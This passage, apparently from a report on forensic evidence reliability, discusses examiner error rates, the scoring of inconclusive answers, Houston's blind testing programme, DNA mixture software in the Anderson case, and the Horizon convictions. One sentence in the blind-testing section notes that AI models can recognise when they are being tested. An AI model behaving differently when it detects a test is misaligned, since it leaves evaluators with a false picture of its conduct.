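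The average also doesn't show how widely examiners differ. According to the podcast episode *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study*, one participant made 13 of the 23 false identifications. Without that person, the rate would fall to about 0.09%. Neither rate reflects the risk to a defendant whose case went to that examiner. Because the participants were anonymous, the examiner's employer cannot use the study to correct the problem.

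Both studies probably make examiners look somewhat more accurate than they are. The 2011 participants were mostly volunteers, who may be better or more conscientious than other examiners, and they knew that researchers would score their answers. But they worked without the verification that laboratories use to catch errors, and many of the pairs were deliberately hard. The two studies are good evidence that most examiners rarely confuse one person's print with another's, but weaker evidence about any particular examiner or about a print as poor and misleading as the one from Madrid.

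### How to count "inconclusive"

Examiners may decline to decide, and researchers disagree about how to score those responses. The scoring method makes little difference to the fingerprint results. In the 2025 study, counting only identifications and exclusions raises the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.3%. In firearms comparison, where examiners decide whether a particular gun marked a bullet or cartridge case, the scoring method can change the result completely.

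In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) gave 173 examiners a hard test. They used steel-jacketed bullets, which take marks poorly, and fired many of them from pistols of the same model made one after another. For bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 false identifications, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive decisions. These results give three very different false positive rates.

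| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as correct | 20 / 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Left out | 20 / 981 | 2.0% |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 / 2,842 | 66.2% |

Monson and colleagues count inconclusive answers in the total but not as errors, which gives the same error rate as counting them as correct. They argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has made no claim about the gun, so the answer cannot be false. Some bullets are too damaged to support an answer, and an examiner who had to choose would be guessing. The Mayfield case gives some support to this argument. The FBI's fingerprint units hardly ever used "inconclusive" when both prints were good enough to compare. The Inspector General thought that, without this option, fear of missing a terrorist could lead an examiner to make a false identification.

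With this method of scoring, caution can hide a lack of skill. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, imagine a method that always answers "inconclusive". Its error rate is zero, the same as that of a method that is always right, but it is useless.

Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, would leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate, as PCAST did, so that it measures how often conclusions are wrong. Kukucka was criticising a study in which handwriting examiners made 114 false positive errors in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Without the inconclusive answers, the rate was 3.6%. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answered that they had not treated inconclusive answers as correct, because such answers also lowered the examiners' rates of correct decisions. They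 had published the rate without inconclusive answers as well.

The choice of whether to count inconclusive answers also largely explains why PCAST put the false positive rate in an earlier firearms study at 1 in 66, or 1.5%, while Monson and colleagues list it at 0.94%. Leaving these answers out also has a drawback, because a laboratory could then improve its rate by answering only the easiest cases. A reader who saw only the rate would not know how many cases the laboratory had avoided.

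Other researchers want to count at least some inconclusive answers as errors. According to Swofford and colleagues, Dror and Scurich proposed in 2020 that "inconclusive" should be counted as wrong when the evidence was good enough for a definite answer. An innocent person does lose something when an examiner could have eliminated their gun but didn't. *How to make better forensic decisions* goes further and objects to offering the option at all, because examiners can use it in tests to avoid the difficult cases that would reveal the limits of their ability.

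Someone would then have to decide when the evidence was good enough. Dror and Scurich suggested using a panel of experts or the majority view in a study, but a majority can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study with 45 cases in which one examiner made an identification although most others had excluded the person. The majority was wrong in 36 of them. Counting every inconclusive answer as an error requires no panel, but the resulting 66% is a poor measure of the danger to innocent people because it counts a failure to clear someone the same as a false accusation.

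Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing how often examiners gave each answer for matching and nonmatching items, instead of reducing the results to two error rates. This is the best of the proposals, because readers can calculate whichever rate they need and see what an inconclusive answer is worth as evidence. In the firearms study, examiners gave inconclusive answers for 65% of bullets from different guns but only 20% of bullets from the same gun, so the answer was about three times as common when the suspect gun had not fired the bullet. A prosecutor who tells jurors that the examiner "could not exclude" the defendant's gun may give them the impression that the result points toward that gun.

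The ratio would differ in easier cases, or in laboratories with different rules. About 7% of the examiners worked under a policy that did not allow them to rule out a gun from its fine marks, so some of their inconclusive answers were due to the policy rather than the bullets.

### Tests that examiners know about

A laboratory needs to know how well its own staff perform, and it cannot learn this from an anonymous national study. Accreditation rules therefore require regular proficiency tests, in which analysts receive samples with known answers. Almost all of these are *declared tests*, meaning that analysts know they are being tested. When it expanded its own programme in 2016, the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said this was true of proficiency testing in every crime laboratory in the country.

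Declared tests can catch an analyst who doesn't know how to do the work, but they are less useful for measuring how often a competent analyst makes mistakes in routine work. Analysts who know they are being tested may take longer, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague for an opinion. Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind* compares this to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know they are being watched. Test samples may also be cleaner than those from a crime scene, and a near-perfect score on easy samples is weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones.

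Examiners can also avoid wrong answers by answering "inconclusive". *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) examines a declared firearms test in which almost half of the answers were inconclusive. The examiners' professional association told laboratories that such answers were sometimes inappropriate, but did not explain how to tell when. A laboratory could therefore accept nearly any number of them without having to conclude that its examiners had done badly.

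Declared tests also start too late. An analyst usually receives a labelled package and returns an answer. The test does not cover the clerk who registers evidence, the storeroom where two samples might get mixed up, or the software that searches for candidates. An error at any of these points can lead to a wrong report even if the analyst does everything right.

### Mock cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which runs the city's crime laboratory, began adding *blind tests* to its ordinary work in 2015. Staff in its quality division prepare evidence with a known answer and submit it as though it came from a real investigation. Case managers handle contact between the police and the analysts, so an analyst would not normally speak to the investigator and discover that the case was invented. The evidence goes through the same steps as any other, up to the final report.

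The laboratory started with blood alcohol and firearms and had added fingerprints and forensic biology by November 2016. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a programme covering six disciplines. The paper's title refers to a 1993 Supreme Court ruling that told judges to consider a method's error rate, which most forensic laboratories could not supply.

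From 2015 to 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples and completed 901. Analysts recognised 51 of them as tests, or about 6% of those completed. This is a minimum, because some analysts may have suspected a test without reporting it. A recognised test is no longer blind, so the laboratory has to keep its mock cases convincing. The same problem arises with AI models that can tell when they are being tested.

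Blood alcohol suits this kind of testing because staff can prepare a sample at an exact concentration. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, the laboratory submitted 317 blind test cases between September 2015 and July 2018. The blood contained no alcohol in 89 cases and had one of five target concentrations in the other 228. The lowest target was 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual legal limit for driving in the United States. Samples near the limit are valuable because a small measurement error could change whether a driver is found to have broken the law.

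Firearms cases take more work and accumulate slowly. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners completed 51 blind cases containing 570 determinations. The laboratory judged no result unsatisfactory, but where the correct answer was an identification or an elimination, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of comparisons. These examiners did not know they were taking a test, so nervousness about a grade cannot be the only reason for the many inconclusive answers in declared tests.

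*Blind testing in firearms* (2022), the laboratory's account of these results, compares an inconclusive answer to a chemical test's detection limit, below which an instrument cannot tell whether a substance is present. It also accepts that such an answer may point to a fault in the examiner's work. The examiner must record a reason, and a second examiner must agree or dispute it. The rule is sensible, but the second examiner knows the first one's answer, as Massey did.

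Blind tests can also expose faults that have nothing to do with the examiner. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre based at Iowa State University, summarised research on blind fingerprint tests that included the computer search. The correct source appeared among the top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time, compared with an estimated 53.4% for prints of that quality. Examiners cannot identify a candidate they never see, and a test that examiners know about and that supplies both prints would not reveal the problem.

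### Objections to blind testing

Ulery and colleagues considered a blind study ideal but doubted that many laboratories could manage one. Test images are fairly easy to slip into electronic work. Physical test samples are harder because they need packaging, paperwork and a record of everyone who has handled them. Monson and colleagues also worried that experimental samples might get mixed up with real evidence. Houston's large laboratory has overcome these difficulties for several kinds of physical evidence. It is less clear that a small laboratory could, particularly if it has a single examiner who knows the local detectives.

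Monson and colleagues also had to obtain informed consent, because they were doing research on volunteers from many employers. A laboratory that checks the quality of its own work, by contrast, can tell its staff in advance that some of their cases will be tests without saying which, so it doesn't have to deceive anyone about the programme's existence.

The work that blind tests require is a more lasting objection. Someone has to invent each case and prepare the evidence, and an analyst then spends time on it that could have gone to a real one. The number of cases a single laboratory can run also limits the benefit. Houston completed about nine blind firearms cases a year. If each counts as one independent test, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 6% after 51 cases without an error, and lowering it to 1% at that pace would take more than 30 years. Counting each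 comparison separately would be faster, but comparisons within a case are not independent, because they share an examiner and often a gun. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* is therefore too optimistic about the programme producing an error rate for every discipline, unless other laboratories run similar tests and combine the results. One laboratory can still use blind tests to detect a serious fault, such as a contaminated instrument or an examiner who is often wrong.

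The laboratory also writes the tests, chooses their difficulty and decides which results are satisfactory. The inconclusive answers (40.3%) did not count against it, and another assessor might have judged some of them differently. An outside body could set the mock cases and publish every answer alongside the correct one. The laboratory's managers would have to help disguise the cases as real ones, but they would no longer grade their own staff.

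## Software that interprets mixed DNA samples

DNA testing could expose wrong hair comparisons because each hair comes from one person. When a sample holds plenty of DNA from a single source, different laboratories reach the same result. A swab from a gun may hold traces of several people, and laboratories can disagree widely about what such a mixture shows. Many laboratories now use software to interpret these mixtures. In March 2026, a US appeals court approved one program's result in a case where the state laboratory could not draw a conclusion from the same data.

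### Why mixtures are hard to read

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at particular places on the chromosomes, called *loci*, where a short sequence repeats. Each version of a locus, or *allele*, has its own number of repeats. A person inherits one allele from each parent, so normally has at most two at each locus. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and an instrument plots each allele as a peak. A taller peak usually means more DNA.

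When a sample contains DNA from only one person, an analyst can often compare its peaks with a suspect's by eye. Three peaks at one locus suggest at least two people, but the analyst can't tell from them which alleles came from the same person. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to separating several overlapping fingerprints. They wrote the review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory.

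Contributors often share alleles, so one peak may combine DNA from two people. When a sample contains only a few cells, the copying process can miss an allele, which analysts call *drop-out*. Stray alleles can also appear, and copying creates small false peaks near the real ones. A short peak might therefore be an artefact or the only trace of another person.

Before they had suitable software, American analysts commonly calculated what share of the population could have contributed to a mixture. This method gave equal weight to every possible combination of alleles, even those that were unlikely given the peak heights. It also assumed that no alleles had dropped out, so it did not suit the faint samples that laboratories were increasingly testing.

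### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

*Probabilistic genotyping* software calculates how well each possible combination of alleles would explain the peaks. Its output is a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observed peaks if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unrelated person did instead.

Suppose two people contributed to a sample. At one locus, the instrument plots peaks for alleles 12, 14 and 17, with heights of 1,200, 1,000 and 200. The main contributor clearly has alleles 12 and 14. If no allele is missing from the plot and none came from contamination, the second person must have allele 17. In the population, 10% of the alleles at this locus are 12s, 20% are 14s and 10% are 17s.

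A second person with alleles 12 and 17 would explain the heights best, because that person's DNA would have raised the 12 peak from 1,000 to 1,200. Suppose the program calculates that the heights are 5% as probable if the second person instead has alleles 14 and 17, and 30% as probable if the person has two copies of 17.

| Second person's alleles | Share of population | Relative probability of the heights | Likelihood ratio for a suspect with these alleles |
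|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 and 17 | 2% | 1 | 40 |
| 14 and 17 | 4% | 0.05 | 2 |
| 17 and 17 | 1% | 0.3 | 12 |
| Any others | 93% | 0 | 0 |

For a random person, the average probability is (0.02 × 1) + (0.04 × 0.05) + (0.01 × 0.3), or 0.025. A suspect with alleles 12 and 17 therefore has a ratio of 1 / 0.025, which is 40. Simpler programs that ignore peak heights would give the same ratio, about 14, to every suspect whose alleles fit.

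The program repeats the calculation at each locus and multiplies the results. Eight loci with a ratio of 40 each would give about 6.6 trillion. This ratio differs from the odds that the suspect contributed, which also depend on the other evidence. The ratio also doesn't show how the DNA got where it was found. People can pick up someone else's DNA by shaking hands and leave it on an object that the other person never touched.

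Most programs also need an analyst to enter the number of contributors. If the analyst in the example had entered three, a suspect with alleles 12 and 14 would no longer be ruled out, because somebody else could have supplied the 17. Entering too few people can wrongly exclude a real contributor. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which analysts at New York City's laboratory underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Some real contributors to these samples then received ratios that supported excluding them.

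In a proficiency test that Butler and colleagues reviewed, laboratories received data from a four-person mixture with some drop-out. They entered three to five contributors, and their likelihood ratios ranged from about 100 to 10²⁸. There were seven false exclusions. The laboratories used different programs and compared different hypotheses, so the number of contributors explains only part of this variation.

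### What known mixtures can test

The likelihood ratio for a sample depends on the model and its assumptions. Butler and colleagues conclude that no single true value exists, so testers can't check a program's ratio against a correct one. But they can mix DNA from known people and check whether the program gives those people ratios above 1 and everyone else ratios below 1.

The size of the ratios is also partly testable. If the model is right, the ratio averages 1 across people who did not contribute to the sample. In the example, 2% of these non-contributors would score 40, 4% would score 2, 1% would score 12 and the rest would score 0. The average is 0.8 + 0.08 + 0.12, or 1. So at most 1 in *x* non-contributors should have a ratio of *x* or more. If more than 1 in 1,000 scored 1,000 or higher, for example, those scores alone would push the average above 1.

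A program that clearly exceeds this limit has a fault, such as wrong population frequencies or an arithmetic error. But a program can pass the test and still be wrong. In the example, the average would still be 1 if the 5% and 30% were badly wrong, because the same numbers go into the top and bottom of the ratios. A poor model of peak heights would instead tend to produce low ratios for people who did contribute. Testers therefore need mixtures with known contributors as well as a long list of strangers.

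The limit does not protect a contributor's relatives. Brothers share many alleles, so an innocent man whose brother handled the gun is much more likely than a stranger to get a high ratio.

Very large ratios cannot be tested directly. Butler and colleagues quote a 2024 article by Buckleton and colleagues, which explains that checking a ratio of a billion requires more than a billion comparisons with known non-contributors. The alternative is *importance sampling*, a statistical shortcut that samples the rare, high-scoring genotypes more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

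### The Anderson case

In October 2019, police searching a house in Pennsylvania found a pistol in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID. Anderson was on parole and could not legally have a gun. The State Police laboratory found DNA from several people on the pistol but could not state "within a degree of scientific certainty" whether any of it matched his.

The authorities sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company that makes a program called TrueAllele. The company treated the sample as a mixture from four people. It reported that the data were 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed than if another white person had.

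Anderson asked the trial court to exclude this result. Federal judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for jurors to hear. The proposed Rule 707 would extend that test to machine output presented without an expert. In *United States v. Anderson*, Judge Brann (2023) admitted the evidence after a two-day hearing. Anderson then pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal that ruling, and was sentenced to 78 months.

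The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on March 26, 2026. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) wrote that TrueAllele was "reliable enough" and that lawyers could challenge any flaws by cross-examining the expert at trial.

The government had presented 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight had been peer-reviewed, and Mark Perlin, who invented the program and founded Cybergenetics, had co-written seven of them. Bove gave Perlin's involvement little weight because the journals' reviewers were anonymous and independent. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist who testified for Anderson, pointed out that peer reviewers do not verify the software. They can judge whether a study's design supports its conclusions, but they generally have to trust its data.

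The false positive rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, came from a 2014 study by Perlin and Virginia's state forensic laboratory. For comparison, Perlin estimated that human analysts wrongly include people 2% to 6% of the time. According to Brann, the researchers compared 100 genotypes from evidence samples with 10,000 random profiles each, making a million comparisons. Because these comparisons used only 100 genotypes, they would probably have missed a fault that affected one evidence sample in 1,000.

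Perlin also testified that only 1 person in 146 trillion would match the gun as strongly as Anderson did. Bove included this figure in the evidence that errors were rare, but Brann had ruled that it was not an error rate for the method. TrueAllele uses the same model to calculate both this number and the 11.5 trillion, so a mistake in the model could make both numbers wrong.

The government offered the defence a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory. If the defence had run 27,000 independent tests and found no false match, the rule of three would show only that the false match rate was below about 1 in 9,000. A rate that low would still make the result strong evidence against Anderson, and the Virginia study found that false positives became rarer as the ratio rose. But no test on that scale could confirm a ratio in the trillions, which has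 to come from the model.

The ratio also leaves out mistakes that happen before the software runs. If a laboratory swapped one sample in 10,000, the risk of a swap would far exceed the risk of a coincidental match. Anderson did not challenge the laboratory's handling of the DNA, and Bove would not speculate about it. A juror who heard only "11.5 trillion" could easily have overlooked the risk of a swap.

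### What agreement between programs proves

Cybergenetics also ran the data from the gun through five programs from other developers. Bove described the programs' ratios as similar to TrueAllele's. Perlin published the numbers in *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an article in Forensic Magazine.

| Program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|
| likeLTD, version 5.5 | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
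| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD, version 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

All six ratios point towards Anderson, but the largest is about 10 billion times the smallest. This spread is partly expected because Lab Retriever and LRmix ignore peak heights, but those two programs also differ from each other by a factor of nearly 50,000. The choice of program could matter to a jury. With a limit of 1 in 1,710, as many as 12 people in a town of 20,000 could match the DNA from the gun as well as Anderson did.

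The programs' agreement makes it unlikely that a coding mistake found only in TrueAllele linked Anderson to the gun. It does not protect against errors that the programs share, because they all used the same laboratory data and one company ran them all. If stray DNA had contaminated the swab, or if the company had given every program the wrong number of contributors, all six results could be misleading. The fingerprint examiners who agreed on Brandon Mayfield had also worked from the same image. A fresh swab from the gun, tested by another laboratory, would have been a more independent check than a seventh program.

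Comparing programs is most useful when they disagree. Butler and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison of EuroForMix with STRmix, a program that 91 US laboratories now use. When the researchers investigated samples on which the two programs' results differed, they found a coding mistake in how EuroForMix handled false peaks.

In 2023, Thompson analysed the different results that STRmix and TrueAllele gave for the same faint DNA sample in a federal criminal case. Both results supported the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the sample, by 24 to 1 for STRmix and by between 1.2 million and 16.7 million to 1 for TrueAllele, depending on the reference population. Thompson compared the calculations locus by locus and concluded that courts need to know the limits within which each program is valid. Perlin and colleagues published a reply in 2024, as did Kalafut and colleagues.

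Such differences may have an innocent explanation. TrueAllele uses fainter peaks than STRmix does, so it may extract information that STRmix discards. But faint peaks are more likely to be noise. Deciding which program handles them better requires samples whose contributors are known.

Greenspoon and colleagues tested TrueAllele and STRmix on 48 such mixtures in 2024. The programs' likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52% of 152 comparisons, but differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26%. The researchers judged that the difference could have changed an analyst's conclusion in only 9% of the comparisons. In the most extreme case, a four-person mixture, TrueAllele's ratio was at least 10 million to 1 against the person having contributed, while STRmix's was at least a million to 1 in favour. A laboratory that runs only one program would not know whether its result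 was among the 9%.

### The dispute over source code

Anderson also wanted to examine TrueAllele's *source code*, the text its programmers wrote. A defence expert testified that software contains an average of six errors per 1,000 lines. *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (The Markup, 2021) reports that the program has 170,000 lines, which at that rate would mean about 1,000 errors. But many software errors are harmless, and an industry average cannot show that a particular result is wrong.

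Bove refused to order disclosure. The court had to decide whether anyone could test TrueAllele, and the defence had what it needed to do so. The defence also had a description of the algorithm and a log of code changes, including bug fixes. One of Anderson's experts had inspected the code in an earlier case, though with less access than he wanted, and he identified no specific fault at the hearing.

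Perlin argues that reading the code could take ten years, whereas anyone can run the program on data. If the program gives the right answers on a wide enough range of known mixtures, a mistake in its code may not matter. The same reasoning supports black-box studies of fingerprint examiners.

But a fault may affect only unusual samples, which the testers may not have included. In 2016, a federal judge gave the defence access to the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed. Nathaniel Adams, who later testified for Anderson, found that the program dropped data from its calculations under certain conditions, and its users had no obvious way to notice. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding fault in STRmix had altered likelihood ratios in 60 criminal cases. Validation had not caught either fault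 before laboratories used the programs on real cases, though neither discovery proves that a jury convicted an innocent person.

Reading the code and testing the program are therefore useful in different ways. Someone reading the code can spot a rule that applies only in rare cases, and a tester can then create a sample that triggers it. McConnell (2026), a lawyer writing in a blog on drug and medical-device litigation, had doubts about this part of the Anderson ruling but welcomed the rest of it.

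Courts have allowed experts to inspect the code without making it public. In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the government reported that Cybergenetics was unwilling to disclose its code, but the government also submitted proposed terms for protecting it. The judge ordered disclosure, as a New Jersey judge had done a few weeks earlier. According to The Markup, experts could examine the code only under strict nondisclosure agreements. These agreements protect the company's trade secrets, but an expert who finds a fault may need a court's permission to tell other defendants about it.

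### What outsiders can learn from public data

Butler and colleagues tried to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is, using only public data. They consider probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures. But after examining 72 published articles, 20 laboratory validation summaries and more than ten years of proficiency tests, they concluded that the public data were not detailed enough for an independent assessment.

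Many of the studies presented likelihood ratios only as points on a graph. They often left out the contributors' genotypes, so a reader could not tell how many alleles the contributors shared. Readers can see from such a graph that ratios generally fall when there is less DNA, but not why the program got a particular sample wrong. Most proficiency tests used easy samples, with plenty of DNA from only one or two people.

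Several laboratories offered to let the NIST team inspect their validation studies privately. The team declined, because outsiders would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. Publishing the data is feasible, at least for research. Riman and colleagues ran STRmix on 265 DNA profiles using three laboratories' settings and released all the likelihood ratios, including 56,857 per laboratory for known non-contributors. For the same input, more than 92% of the ratios agreed within a factor of ten.

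Anderson cited a 2024 appeals ruling that relied on a draft of the NIST review. Bove replied that the final version no longer included the concern that the field lacked accepted criteria for complex, faint mixtures. The final version kept the finding about public data, but Bove held that the law does not require that kind of outside review when a method has passed peer review and gained general acceptance.

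This answers whether jurors may hear the evidence, but they would still have to decide how far to trust it for this particular sample. Butler and colleagues warn against applying a program's overall record to an individual case and recommend looking at its results on known samples of similar complexity. Bove pointed out that one study had tested TrueAllele on mixtures of up to ten people, more than twice as many as in the mixture from the gun. Success on harder samples is reassuring, but the number of people is only one source of difficulty. A four-person mixture with very little DNA from the suspect can be harder to interpret than a larger mixture in which everyone left plenty.

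### Audits that comply without setting limits

A laboratory has to validate the software under its own conditions before using it on real cases. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board published requirements for this validation in 2020 as *ASB 018*. In the Anderson case, Cybergenetics submitted a document explaining paragraph by paragraph how TrueAllele complied, and Brann counted this in the program's favour.

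Jin and colleagues examined five validation reports from four US laboratories, all on versions of STRmix. They found that all five could pass as compliant with the ASB 018 standard, although three were written before it. ASB's factsheet says validation should establish the range of DNA profiles on which a program works. None of the laboratories used the errors they observed to set such a range.

New York City's laboratory wrote that some false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". In a later report, it argued that trained analysts would recognise and correct certain wrong results, but it had not tested whether they could. In Maryland's tests, up to 1.3% of the results for non-contributors were false positives, and up to 16% of those for real contributors were false negatives. Maryland's laboratory concluded that the program had performed as expected, but it had not set acceptable rates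 in advance. The laboratories in Maryland and Palm Beach also gave STRmix the true number of contributors, which analysts do not know in real cases.

Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard, which requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of entering the wrong number of contributors. A laboratory can do both without measuring how often its analysts' mistakes lead to wrong results.

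The researchers interpreted each requirement as leniently as possible, so an accreditation body might have rejected some of these reports. They examined only five of the roughly 100 reports that probably exist, and none of the five concerns TrueAllele. Two of the researchers, including Adams, often testify as experts in cases involving such software. But the reports are public, so anyone can check the findings. The findings are good evidence that a laboratory can claim compliance with ASB 018 without having found the limits of its software.

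Clear limits can affect whether courts admit DNA results. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, United States v. Ortiz and United States v. Johnston, in which judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. According to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a case summary by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, six biological relatives had used the comforter at issue, which made the analysis unusually complex.

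Such rulings give laboratories a reason to keep their limits vague, because a defence lawyer can use a stated limit to challenge a result. A revised standard could weaken that incentive by requiring every laboratory to publish the known samples on which its software failed and the limits it set because of those failures.

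## The Post Office Horizon convictions and the presumption that computers work

Hunter Anderson's lawyers could run TrueAllele on DNA from known people, but in Britain, hundreds of people who ran local post offices were prosecuted over shortfalls calculated by Horizon, an accounting program they had no way to test. The Post Office, a state-owned company, brought most of the prosecutions itself. Courts presumed that the computer was working unless the defendant had evidence that it was not. Most of the records that could have provided that evidence belonged to the Post Office or to Fujitsu, which ran the software.

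### How Horizon calculated a shortfall

Most British post offices are small shops run by self-employed managers called subpostmasters. Subpostmasters pay out pensions and take in bank deposits as well as selling stamps, so they handle large amounts of the Post Office's cash. Horizon, the computer system the Post Office introduced from 1999, recorded these transactions and every delivery of cash and stock. At the end of each accounting period, it calculated how much cash the branch should have. The subpostmaster then counted the cash and entered the total. If the total was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

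The count was a direct measurement, but Horizon calculated the expected figure from everything it had recorded. A shortfall could mean that someone had stolen money, given a customer too much or typed in the wrong amount. It could also mean that the software had recorded something that never happened.

In October 2015, for example, a subpostmistress serving Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to clear, and when she kept pressing the key, Horizon recorded the same delivery three more times. Its total was now £32,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. Fujitsu then found 112 such duplicates going back to 2010.

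This error was fairly easy to prove because a second record showed that the £8,000 had been sent only once, so it could not have arrived four times. Subpostmasters had no second record for most of their transactions with customers.

Subpostmasters also had little time to investigate. From 2005, they could no longer carry a disputed shortfall forward in the branch accounts. To open the next accounting period, they had to pay the money or accept it as a debt to the Post Office. They could call a helpline, but Horizon had no option for recording a dispute. Some paid from their savings. Others entered a false cash count to keep the branch open while they looked for the mistake, and so committed the crime of false accounting.

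### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, south-west of London, in 2005. Shortfalls appeared almost at once, and she covered some of them with her own money and some she had borrowed. In January 2008, Post Office auditors found about £74,000 missing. Misra admitted false accounting but denied theft, and her trial on that charge began in October 2010.

Theft by staff was another possible explanation, since she had earlier suspected some of her staff of stealing. Her lawyers also argued that Horizon might be wrong. They hired a computer expert to look for faults, but the expert received transaction data for only part of the period. Judges refused the defence's requests to halt the case over the missing material.

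The prosecutor told the jury that anyone using a faulty computer would notice the fault on the screen or in the printouts. The Post Office already knew of a fault that users would not notice. It is the first entry in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), which lists Horizon's faults and the years they occurred. If a subpostmaster pressed "cancel" at a certain point while closing the accounts and then carried on, Horizon removed a discrepancy from the branch's books but left it in the Post Office's central accounts. The branch appeared to balance, and Horizon showed no warning.

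This fault affected about 60 branches in 2010. Notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff warned that it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's data. One proposed solution was to change the branches' figures remotely, which the notes said could lead to questions about tampering. The Post Office's criminal lawyers received a description of the fault on October 8, three days before Misra's trial began, but did not pass it on to the defence.

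The fault cannot have caused Misra's shortfall, because it arose in a version of Horizon introduced after she lost her branch. But it contradicted what the jury heard about how easily a user would spot an error. The jury convicted Misra, who was eight weeks pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

Jurors also heard that thousands of branches used Horizon, which suggested that it was reliable. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because prosecutors see only the accounts with shortfalls, and software errors are far more common among those than among all accounts. Suppose 10,000 branches close their accounts every month, and one account in 10,000 contains a large false shortfall. The software is right 99.99% of the time but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters steal similar amounts in another 24 accounts that year, a third of all large shortfalls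 are false.

### Who held the records

Four kinds of record could have helped to decide whether a shortfall was real.

| Record | What it could show | Who held it | When it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit data, a stored copy of each branch's transactions | Duplicate or unexplained entries | Fujitsu, which supplied extracts to the Post Office | During some prosecutions, often only in part |
| Known error log | Whether other branches had met the same fault | Fujitsu | During civil litigation that ended in 2019 |
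| Records of remote changes | Whether Fujitsu staff had altered a branch's data | Fujitsu, whose records were incomplete | During the same litigation, after a former employee spoke publicly in 2015 |
| Cash counts, receipts and delivery slips | Whether Horizon's entries matched real events | The branch | Available from the start, but suspended subpostmasters usually lost access |

The audit data was the obvious place to begin, but the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining it. Its contract with Fujitsu covered a fixed number of extracts a year, and it had to pay extra for more. The data was also not a fully independent check, because if a fault created a false entry before Horizon stored the transaction, the audit copy would contain the same entry. To expose the error, someone had to compare the data with a record from outside the system, such as a delivery slip or a customer's bank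 statement.

An investigator could use the error log to learn what to look for. Without it, a subpostmaster had to find a fault alone, even though Fujitsu's engineers might already have described it. Defendants therefore needed records to find a fault, but had to point to a specific fault to justify requesting those records.

The evidence against Horizon came out when 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. A group that size could pay for lawyers and a computer expert, and the court could order the Post Office to disclose documents. In December 2019, the High Court (2019) found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, concluded that a party needs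 a realistic case with carefully prepared evidence. Few people facing a criminal trial alone could have prepared such a case.

In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others. It held that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a proven loss and had left defendants to prove that no money was missing.

By the usual count, Horizon cases led to more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office. By January 2024, courts had overturned only 93. That May, Parliament passed an act that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, and Scotland passed its own. The acts spared people years of individual appeals, but nobody examined each shortfall individually, and ministers accepted that some guilty people would be cleared. We therefore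 cannot calculate an error rate from these cases, just as we cannot from the hair exonerations.

### Why Parliament dropped the old rule

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 restricted the use of computer evidence. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the main conditions. Anyone relying on a statement in a computer-produced document had to show two things:

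- There were no reasonable grounds to believe that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
- The computer had been working properly, or any fault had not affected the document's production or accuracy.

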